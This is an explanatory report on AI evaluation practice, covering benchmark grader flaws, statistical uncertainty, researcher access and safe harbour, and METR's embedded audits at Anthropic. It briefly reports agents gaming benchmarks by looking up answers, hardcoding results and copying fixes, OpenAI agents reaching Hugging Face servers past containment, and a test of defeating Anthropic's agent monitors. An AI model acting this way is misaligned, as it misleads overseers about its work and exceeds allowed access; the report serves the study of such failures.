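The best solution is probably to test each model twice, once in a shared harness and once in the harness that its developer recommends, and to publish both scores with their costs. Evaluators should spend similar amounts of time adjusting the set-up for each model. They should make these adjustments on different tasks from the ones they use for the final score, or they will fit the set-up to the test. As a starting point, the International Network suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for adjustments and the rest for the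 final score.

### Do outsiders get too little out of the models?

OpenAI argues that a test with a weak harness or a small budget can understate what a model can do. GPT-5.5, for example, did better on OpenAI's long hacking exercises when the harness condensed long conversations. In the AI Security Institute's hacking tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI wants evaluators to describe such a result as a lower bound. It advises them on elicitation and asks them to run at least one test of its models in Codex, its own coding software.

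The argument holds for dangerous abilities, but it applies to developers too. As the last section described, METR got one of Anthropic's models to score more than twice as high as Anthropic did.

OpenAI's argument about elicitation also applies only to low scores. It is a good reason to distrust a reassuring result, but an outsider who finds a dangerous ability using a poor harness has still found it. The argument has less force against tests of everyday products, where the evaluator wants to know what an ordinary customer gets.

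Developers are partly responsible for weak elicitation too. Axios reports that outside testers often share a single connection and quickly reach its usage limit. A company that imposes such a limit can't fairly fault the testers for not trying hard enough.

OpenAI also suggests the open-source version of Codex as a shared harness for comparing coding agents from different companies. This would be convenient, since anyone can inspect the code, but evaluators would be testing every company's model in software that OpenAI wrote. Given the Princeton results, they should at least check whether OpenAI's models do unusually well in it.

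### Check the graders

OpenAI found that many of the tests in SWE-bench Verified rejected correct code. It examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems.

In 35.5% of cases, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One required a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single fault, but the tests came from a programmer's fix for three faults and checked all three.

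OpenAI looked at problems its model had failed, so the 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems make up about 16% of the full 500. But the best published score was 80.9%, so any model that hadn't seen the answers may have been unable to solve much of the remaining 19%.

Examining only failures also means that an audit finds tests that are too strict but misses tests that are too lenient. In February, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's next audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, found both kinds of flawed test in that benchmark. It estimated that about 30% of the 731 tasks were broken, including some with tests that accept incomplete fixes, and withdrew the recommendation.

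The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If only 70% of the tasks were sound, the model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests or cheating could explain some of these passes. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

Expert review didn't keep errors out of FrontierMath either. Mathematicians had checked every problem, and second reviews of a random sample suggested that about 1 in 20 needed correction. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By June 12, Epoch had corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, a total of 42%.

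backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a news digest, reports that the corrections raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly similar. The errors therefore did more harm to claims about how much mathematics the models could do than to claims about which model was best. This is another reason to state the claim first.

If an AI model marks the answers, human experts should mark a sample of the same answers, and the evaluator should report how often the model and the experts agree. Proof-checking software is more reliable, but it can't check whether the original problem was translated correctly into its language. For a newer set of 68 mathematics problems, Epoch AI uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. An AI system translated 18 of the 68 problems into Lean, and Epoch warns that errors may remain.

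### Read the transcripts

A model can get the right answer in the wrong way, or fail because of a fault in the test. Evaluators can often detect these problems only by reading the transcripts, the full records of what the model wrote and did. Kapoor and colleagues had language models search 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks for suspicious patterns, then checked a sample of the flagged cases by hand.

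In eight cases, an agent had found the answer to its task online. Other agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. Agents also made mistakes that a score would hide, such as booking a flight with the wrong credit card. Web benchmarks typically give zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a customer's card details, although any customer would prefer the one that declines.

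Flaws in the tests caused some of the agent's failures. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent encountered at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. On one benchmark, the harness and the task gave conflicting instructions about what to do when the agent couldn't find an answer.

The researchers' most serious discovery was that the official harness for TAU-bench, a customer service benchmark, included real test tasks among its worked examples. They had already paid for runs using that harness, but they threw out the results.

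Checking flagged cases by hand shows how often the search raised false alarms but not how much cheating it missed, so eight is a minimum. Kapoor and colleagues have published all their transcripts, which lets other researchers look for the rest.

### Report every run and the uncertainty

The report should list every run, including the ones the evaluator threw out, with the reasons. It should also give the uncertainty in each score, which is often larger than the differences that companies advertise.

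Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 independent tasks. The standard error is the typical gap between this score and the one the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. For a success rate *p* on *n* tasks, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the 80% score, from 72% to 88%.

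Suppose one model solves 80 of 100 tasks and a rival solves 85 of another 100. Both scores contain error, so the standard error of the rival's 5-point lead is 5.4 points, and the lead may well be noise. Each model would have to attempt about 450 tasks before a 5-point lead was statistically significant by the usual standard.

Giving both models the same tasks can reduce noise in the comparison. Tasks that both models solve or both fail don't affect the lead, so only tasks that one model solves and the other doesn't can add noise. The table shows three ways to get a 5-point lead on the same 100 tasks. The last column gives the probability that two equally good models would split the tasks only one of them solved at least this unevenly.

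| Solved only by the leader | Solved only by the rival | Standard error of the lead | Probability if the models are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 2.2 points | 6% |
| 10 | 5 | 3.8 points | 30% |
| 17 | 12 | 5.4 points | 46% |

The last row shows the expected result if the models' successes are unrelated, in which case using the same tasks gains nothing. In practice, models tend to fail the same tasks, so using the same tasks for both usually makes the comparison more precise. But even the most favourable row falls just short of the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance. Evaluators also need to publish each model's result on each task, because readers can't calculate these figures from two overall scores.

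This assumes that the tasks are independent. If 100 questions are five nearly identical versions each of 20 stories, the test may contain little more information than 20 questions would, and the standard error rises from 4 points to about 9. The ChatGPT Health study had this problem because its 64 answers on emergencies came from only four cases. Repeating a task shows how consistent a model is, but it doesn't make the set of tasks more representative.

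A score of zero failures also needs an error margin. Suppose a model behaves safely in 300 independent trials. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The trials therefore rule out only failure rates above about 1% at 95% confidence. The 95% upper limit after *n* trials without a failure is about 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials with no failures.

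At a failure rate of 1%, a product that handles a million requests a day would fail 10,000 times a day. This calculation holds only if the trials resemble those requests. It gives little reassurance about attackers, who don't choose their requests at random and can keep using whatever works.

### Let the developer correct errors, without a veto

A developer can spot mistakes that an outsider would miss, so the evaluator should send it a draft, set a deadline for comments, and correct any errors. The developer can reasonably ask for the removal of trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. But the evaluator should decide what the report concludes, and should publish any serious objection it rejects and explain why it rejected it.

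METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol did not formally meet this standard. METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR says the teams informally agreed to check only for confidential information, and that it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that relied on non-public information. METR discloses this and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

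OpenAI apparently didn't misuse its veto, but even an unused veto can affect a report, because the evaluator knows about it while writing. The solution is to put the informal understanding in the contract, with a list of what the developer may remove and a right for the evaluator to say that something is missing.

### A test that looked for failures

Critics of AI can also design unfair tests. Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), one of the best-known studies of AI failures, drew objections within days. It tested reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, on four puzzles. The design had strengths. The researchers could make each puzzle gradually harder, used a simulator to check every move, and analysed 25 attempts by each model at each difficulty level.

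The models' accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain difficulty. They also wrote less reasoning as they approached that point, although they were well below their output limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities for planning tasks".

Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that some of the puzzles used in *The Illusion of Thinking* were impossible. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, under rules about who may be left with whom. Six or more pairs can't all get across if the boat holds only three people, but the study counted the models' answers to these puzzles as failures. Running a simple solver on each puzzle beforehand would have caught this.

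Lawsen's other main objection concerned the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to list them all. Lawsen argued that the models had learned the method but didn't write out such long answers in full. When he asked for a short program to solve the puzzle with 15 disks, several models did very well, though he admits he ran too few trials for a firm conclusion.

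The limit on the length of answers doesn't explain the result. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the study's limit of 64,000. Most models failed before nine disks, where the solution takes about 5,000. Lawsen first blamed the limit, but corrected this after readers objected, and now argues that the models choose to stop early. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with a limit of 30,000 tokens, and no model reached it.

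A small, constant error rate could produce a similar collapse. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time, and can't correct its mistakes, has an 8% chance of completing the 255 moves for eight disks and almost no chance of completing the 1,023 moves for 10. That would be a weakness, but it wouldn't show that the model had suddenly lost the ability to reason. A model can avoid this weakness by writing a program, which is useful to a programmer but doesn't show that the model can carry out the steps itself. Shojaee and colleagues also found that giving models an explicit algorithm didn't help them.

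A replication, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), used only River Crossing puzzles that had a solution. Models solved some with more than 100 pairs, but still did much worse on the Tower of Hanoi. Apple's River Crossing result therefore came largely from a faulty test, while the Tower of Hanoi result has held up better. Shojaee and colleagues could have defended the narrower claim that these models were unreliable at carrying out long sequences of exact steps.

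## What access do academic evaluators need, and who grants it?

Anyone with an account could repeat Lawsen's puzzle tests, which only required asking the model questions and reading its answers. Other evaluations require a model without its safeguards, access to its internal calculations, or records of its training. Developers control access to all of these. They give some early access to government institutes and a few non-profits, but most university researchers have to use the public product.

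### What each kind of access can show

The table gives one question that each kind of access can answer and one thing it leaves uncertain.

| Access | A question it can answer | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | What advice does an ordinary patient get? | Whether the model or a filter caused a refusal |
| A stable programming interface | Which of two models solves more tasks? | What either could do without safeguards |
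| A version without safeguards | What could an attacker get if the safeguards failed? | How often the safeguards fail |
| Reasoning traces | Was a low score a refusal or a lack of ability? | Whether the written reasoning is complete |
| Model internals | Is there a hidden behaviour that ordinary tests miss? | What in the training caused it |
| Training data | Did the data include the test questions? | How much the model learned from them |

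The Mount Sinai team needed only the public product because it wanted to know what patients would see. A programming interface (API) is better for comparing models because it lets a researcher's software send each one thousands of questions, as long as the model version behind it stays the same.

Tests of dangerous knowledge usually need a version of the model without safeguards. Opus 4 mostly refused to answer one SecureBio test, so a university group with an ordinary account would have learned little from it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) adds that outsiders often can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from software around it. The difference matters because if the refusal came from a software filter, an attacker who gets past the filter may face no other safeguard.

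A model's reasoning traces, its written working, can help explain why it refused a request or failed a task. The Information reported that Astra shows less of its reasoning, and if so, outsiders may be losing some of this evidence.

### What black-box tests cannot settle

An evaluator who has a model's reasoning traces and a version without safeguards still has only black-box access, because they can't see the model's internals. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from grey-box access, which gives a partial view of the internals or lets the evaluator train the model further, and white-box access, which gives a full view.

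One success in a black-box test is enough to prove that a model can do something dangerous, but black-box testing can't prove that the model has no dangerous behaviour, because nobody can try every input. Suppose a model has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the user types a particular phrase. If the phrase is five words long and each word comes from a list of 10,000, there are 10²⁰ possible phrases. Trying a million of them every second would take about three million years.

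White-box access can help evaluators narrow the search for backdoors. Gradients, for example, measure how much the model's output would change if each part of the input or the model changed slightly. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes tests that look for unusual patterns in the gradients as a sign of a backdoor. Charnock and colleagues think backdoors would remain very hard to find with black-box access, even for an evaluator who also had the full training data.

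Grey-box access can also reduce the number of queries that ordinary tests need. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). If a model would answer a yes-or-no question with a dangerous "yes" once in 10,000 attempts, a black-box evaluator would have to ask about 30,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing it, while an evaluator who could read the probabilities might need to ask only once. The advantage shrinks for long answers, because a model can express the same dangerous instructions in many different ways.

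Tlaie and Farrell compare black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope, though they acknowledge that even developers have limited insight into how their models work. Most of the evidence for white-box testing comes from open-weight models, and Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried it on a closed one. White-box testing would probably help with closed models too, but nobody has measured how much.

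### Access levels for the European Code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls on the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, matched to three standards in the Code. Each level includes the access in the levels below it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Working days | Standard in the Code |
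|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including reasoning traces and versions without safeguards | Standing instructions to the model, topics in its training data, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 | Best practice |
| AL2 | Further training on the evaluator's data, probabilities of output words | Detailed methods of internal tests, more deployment settings | At least 20 | State of the art |
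| AL3 | Full view of internal calculations and safety filters | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports | More than 20 | More innovative |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, and AL2 for models that are significantly more capable than their predecessors. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for developers today. In practice, evaluators have often had less access than even AL1, and the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 got only a week.

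These levels are the researchers' own interpretation of the Code. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the same three levels but moves full reasoning traces and the model's standing instructions from AL1 to AL2. A university and a developer could therefore agree on "AL1 access" but expect it to include different things.

The levels also describe what access approved evaluators should receive, but not which evaluators a developer should approve. Getting approved is the first problem for most university groups.

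### Accounts, prices and disappearing models

In early 2024, the terms of service for ordinary accounts on the leading AI products prohibited much of what safety researchers do. Longpre and colleagues give the example of jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safeguards. A researcher testing whether a jailbreak works has to do the same thing as an attacker, and the company can respond by closing the researcher's account. This may also end the researcher's other projects on that company's models.

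Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. In the one case they describe, Midjourney repeatedly suspended Reid Southen, an artist who had investigated plagiarism in the images its generator produces. Southen co-wrote the paper.

This evidence is enough to show that accounts were suspended, but not how often. It came from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, who had reason to remember bad experiences. But these discussions left out anyone whom the terms had deterred from starting research. Longpre and colleagues also say that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely, so many researchers broke them without losing their accounts.

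Legal threats are rarer but could be much more expensive. In the United States, a company could sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under a copyright law against bypassing technical protections. OpenAI has already made a related argument in seeking to dismiss a New York Times lawsuit, alleging that the newspaper's investigation of its model amounted to hacking.

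Price is a more routine obstacle. Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 trials, which would cost $6,000 at $2 per trial, roughly the average in the Princeton-led comparison of AI agents. Testing six new models a year this way would cost $36,000, excluding salaries.

Academics also need the model to stay the same while they study it. Because OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update so quickly, two groups testing "GPT-4o" a week apart could have tested different models. OpenAI continuously updates ChatGPT Health, which may be good for patients, but nobody can repeat the Mount Sinai tests on the same product. If a company retires a model, other researchers can no longer check earlier findings about it.

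Some models never reach academics. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had no access to ChatGPT Health in Australia, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned release. Withholding an unreliable model from the public is sensible, but it also prevents outsiders from studying why the model failed.

Safeguards also limit what academic evaluators can learn, though less obviously. A university group that tests the hacking ability of the public version of Astra measures the model and its safeguards together. A low score could mean that the safeguards work, but it is little evidence of what the model could do for someone who got past them, or for OpenAI's own staff.

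### A safe harbour for researchers

Longpre and colleagues want companies to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith (a legal safe harbour) and not to suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbour). The technical safe harbour would include an appeal for anyone whose account a company closes by mistake. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour.

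The researchers would also have to protect other people's data, report flaws promptly and keep dangerous details secret for an agreed period, usually 90 days after the report. The company could not be the only judge of whether a researcher had acted in good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic reserved for themselves in 2024. The promises would not protect anyone from criminal charges, for example over illegal images, so researchers would still need help from governments for some work.

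Attackers could exploit these promises by pretending to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues have a good answer for the legal promise. Its protection depends on what people did, so anyone who misused the results or failed to report a flaw would lose it. The technical promise is harder to keep because a company has to decide whether to block an account before it knows what the user will do with the answers.

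One proposal is to let universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers in advance and give them traceable access keys. The vetting body would be responsible for any misuse. Meta has used a similar arrangement for research on its social media data, with the University of Michigan as the intermediary. The proposal would reduce a company's power to favour friendly researchers, although the company could regain much of that power by choosing the intermediaries.

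The proposal has support in policy circles. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, argues that a safe harbour would produce more evidence about AI risks. Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang worked on both the report and the proposal, so the endorsement isn't fully independent. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that the law needed to explicitly cover tests for problems such as bias and toxicity, as well as security flaws. He also said that examples of research that legal fears had prevented would help the campaign, which suggests that it didn't have many.

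Companies have adopted parts of the idea. After reading an early draft of the 2024 paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research", though the authors found its scope ambiguous. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also run channels for reporting some kinds of flaw. These channels are useful, but researchers still need to know that the company won't punish them for how they found the flaw.

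*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), another paper led by Longpre, called for standard flaw reports, broader reporting programmes with legal protection, and a way to alert every company affected, since one jailbreak can work on several companies' models. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports. Google recognised four types of prompt-based attack but accepted only three in its main programme. OpenAI's security form had seven fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI systems, had 53. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

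*FLARE-AI* also introduces a shared form that can send one flaw report to several organisations. Its designers consulted 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The form should save researchers time, but it can't make a company fix the flaw or keep the researcher's account open.

### The developers' reasons for limits

Developers have good reasons to restrict some kinds of access. A model without safeguards could help a dishonest evaluator plan a cyberattack. The probabilities behind a model's answers can reveal details of its design. An evaluator who works with several companies might accidentally pass on one company's methods to another. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time.

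Hurel and colleagues list seven types of security risk, including model theft, accidental leaks, stolen passwords and accounts left open after the work ends. They wrote their report for the defence think tank RUSI with support from Google, and staff from frontier developers took part in the workshops behind it. They rate how severe each risk could be, which doesn't show that evaluators often cause leaks. Charnock and colleagues consider such leaks unlikely.

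Several safeguards could reduce these risks. Evaluators can analyse a model's internals through an interface to the developer's servers, without getting a copy of the model. Developers can also issue temporary accounts, record what evaluators do and limit them to the information they need. Tlaie and Farrell would prefer evaluators to work on the developer's premises, but considered this unfeasible in 2025. Some companies have since tried it, as the next section describes.

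These measures protect trade secrets better than they prevent misuse. If a model without safeguards gives an evaluator instructions for a weapon, it makes little difference where the model is stored. Vetting the people involved is probably more important for that kind of access. Confidentiality agreements can also help, but they are a particular problem for academics, who need to publish. METR's agreement with OpenAI shows how such a contract can give the developer a veto over conclusions.

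Security is a weak reason to refuse many of the things academics ask for. A developer reveals no secrets by announcing changes to a model, keeping old versions of its public models available for a year or explaining why it closed an account. It could object to the cost of keeping old versions, which use computing power that could serve customers.

### Free credits and their expiry

Some developers and cloud companies run programmes that give researchers free credits. The credits make expensive studies possible, but they can also give the company some influence over the researchers. Longpre and colleagues reported in 2024 that applicants sometimes heard nothing back, and that knowing someone at OpenAI seemed to help.

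Adan and colleagues examined the published terms of the programmes that African evaluation projects had used. As of December 2025, none offered long-term access that renewed automatically. OpenAI didn't say how long its support lasted, Anthropic required a new application for each project, and Amazon's credits ran in 12-month cycles. None of the commercial programmes disclosed its rules on what researchers could publish. OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage policies still applied, so free credits didn't necessarily permit researchers to run tests that those policies prohibited.

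When the credits run out, researchers may be unable to test the next model. Their benchmark paper can then remain in circulation with scores for models that hardly anyone uses. One response is to make the benchmark cheaper to run. AfroBench, which covers 64 African languages, has a smaller version that others could afford to run.

### Who controls the tests?

The twelve African projects that Adan and colleagues studied show how much the source of the resources matters. This table gives five of them.

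| Project | Main resources | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Sunbird AI: speech recognition in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu | Foundation grant | High, limited by cost |
| SAfriSenti: sentiment in five Southern African languages | University computers and paid cloud services | High, limited by reliance on volunteers |
| InkubaLM: a small model for African languages | Free Microsoft credits | Partial |
| Uhura: science questions and truthfulness in six languages | Free OpenAI credits | Partial |
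| IrokoBench: translated tests in 17 languages | Five short-term sources | Partial |

Sunbird and SAfriSenti got the highest ratings, but their teams trained or adapted their own models, so they didn't need a frontier developer's permission to test them. The Uhura team tested closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and either company could have ended the team's access. These cases don't show how a university could study closed frontier models while remaining highly independent. None of the projects documented access to a model before its release.

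More computing power would not have solved every problem. Sunbird used powerful processors for only about 20 hours. In another project, a team in Barcelona tested a model for analysing fetal ultrasound scans using a single consumer graphics card. Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans from 120 patients, and ten people from African institutions were credited as co-authors for collecting images, but the Barcelona team did the design and analysis.

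To see whether this division of labour was limited to poorer countries, Adan and colleagues also examined three joint tests run by an international network of government institutes between November 2024 and July 2025. The institutes that led the tests also ran the models. Among the ten members, only Kenya and Canada had no record of running a model in any of the three. Canada is rich, so lack of money can't be the whole explanation. Either country may have chosen its role, and the reports may omit some of the work they did.

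In the July 2025 test, Singapore ran Kenya's ten fraud and phishing tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring guides. AI models did some of the scoring and disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the model. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff could read the Kiswahili answers and see where the scores were wrong, but there is no record that they could change the scoring or run the test again.

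## What can auditors working inside a company add?

University groups mostly study frontier models from outside, using an ordinary account and whatever the developer has published. Since March 2026, a few evaluators have also worked inside the companies as embedded assessors. They spend days or months on the developer's premises or in its systems, with access to internal records and staff. They can check claims that outside testing cannot settle, such as OpenAI's statement that it kept one of Astra's safety tests out of training. But the company decides what they see and usually has some say over what they publish.

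*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR carried out the first embedded assessment at Anthropic. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Outsiders can't easily test such systems remotely, because the systems depend on the company's live infrastructure. On-site inspection is already common in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

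### How an audit runs

An audit begins with a claim and a standard to judge it by. In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research substantially, but by less than a factor of two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR checked Anthropic's account against the company's early warning threshold for risks from automated research and published its conclusions on November 5 in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

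The auditor then needs evidence that the public doesn't have. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report, in which its central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2. According to Brinsa, the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR checked the claim by doing its own calculation with figures from the private report, which showed that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement was therefore true on that measure, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

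Many audits involve too many records to read in full, so it matters who picks the sample. Suppose that 10 of a company's 1,000 incident files describe a serious failure. An auditor who reads 100 files at random has a 65% chance of finding at least one of the 10, and reading 250 raises the chance to 94%. If the company picks the files, the auditor can't calculate this chance.

METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. According to the Associated Press story *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, published by KSL, METR also thought the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

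Before publication, the auditor and the company have to decide how to handle confidential material. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive documents to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise them. The public can read a redacted report, while the board, executives and sometimes a regulator get the full one. METR tries to mark which of its conclusions rely on non-public evidence, as it did in its updated review of Anthropic's February risk report.

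A published conclusion can go out of date quickly. METR's verdict on the July models appeared almost four months later, and by then Anthropic had finished training at least two newer models. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and want audit reports to lapse automatically when those conditions change.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues call their four grades of audit AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

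| Level | What the auditor does | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company, and mainly assesses a particular system | Yes. This is the best current practice and the suggested starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Gets more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and looks at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
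| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted, and examines the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Does enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet |

Ruling out deception is hard because auditors can't tell from the documents they see whether others exist. An auditor at the highest level would need some way to know that the company's records were complete, including its records of what its computers had been running. Brundage and colleagues want companies and funders to pay for research on ways to verify this, and think the leading developers should start with pilots.

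Moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2 mostly shifts the audit's focus from the model to the company. Auditors can learn little from a model's behaviour in a test about whether the company would notice the same model misbehaving in the company's own systems. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's servers because of both weak containment and the agents' own choices. Brundage and colleagues also want audits to cover deliberate misuse, security against theft, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots.

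### The Frontier Risk Report

In its November 2025 progress report, METR proposed to study the risk of losing control of AI at each company as a whole, then combine the results into an industry-wide assessment.

The first attempt was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR asked whether AI agents working inside these companies might intentionally cause harm, and grouped its evidence under means (what the agents could do), motive (why they might try) and opportunity. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies let METR test internal models, read their chains of thought and review non-public evidence about how the companies controlled their agents.

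METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence it published. This power was narrower than OpenAI's veto over METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR also stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no company had redacted anything else important to its conclusions, so readers who can't see the evidence still know roughly how much is missing.

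Studying four companies together makes it harder to mistake one company's practices for the industry's. But METR could not require companies to take part, so one with something to hide could have stayed out.

### How much faster is Anthropic working?

In its most ambitious assessment so far, METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to notice dangers and prepare for them. METR published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the same day as its review of the company's risk report.

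METR's work ran from August 12 to October 29, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Its team saw data on training and computing power, and test results for unreleased Anthropic models. The team also examined staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). But METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the unreleased models themselves.

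METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate depends heavily on the method.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| Anthropic's benchmark index, including newer unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
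| Different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other companies' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |

The internal data raised the central estimate only slightly, from 1.7 to 1.9, but they helped to rule out another explanation. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. The data on unreleased models make that interpretation much harder to defend.

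METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply increased its computing power faster than before. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, though it was very unsure of that number. If the pace has doubled and the guess is right, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI help.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates of the benefit. In informal polls, users of the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because speeding up employees doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree. If AI makes a researcher 12 times as fast at half of their work and doesn't help with the other half, they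 finish all of it only about 1.8 times as fast.

The acceleration may also be smaller than it looks. As Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR warned that the acceleration might apply only to tasks a computer can grade, not to "messy" ones. Infobae adds that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and wasn't confident in this conclusion.

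NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team. According to thezvi, the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so its finding probably wasn't just a result of its expectations. Anthropic's interests are less clear. The company was about to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome rapid progress, but the finding also embarrassed its chief executive, who had just called for the industry to slow down.

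The most serious limit is that outsiders can't check the result. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would give rivals "a roadmap for others to go faster".

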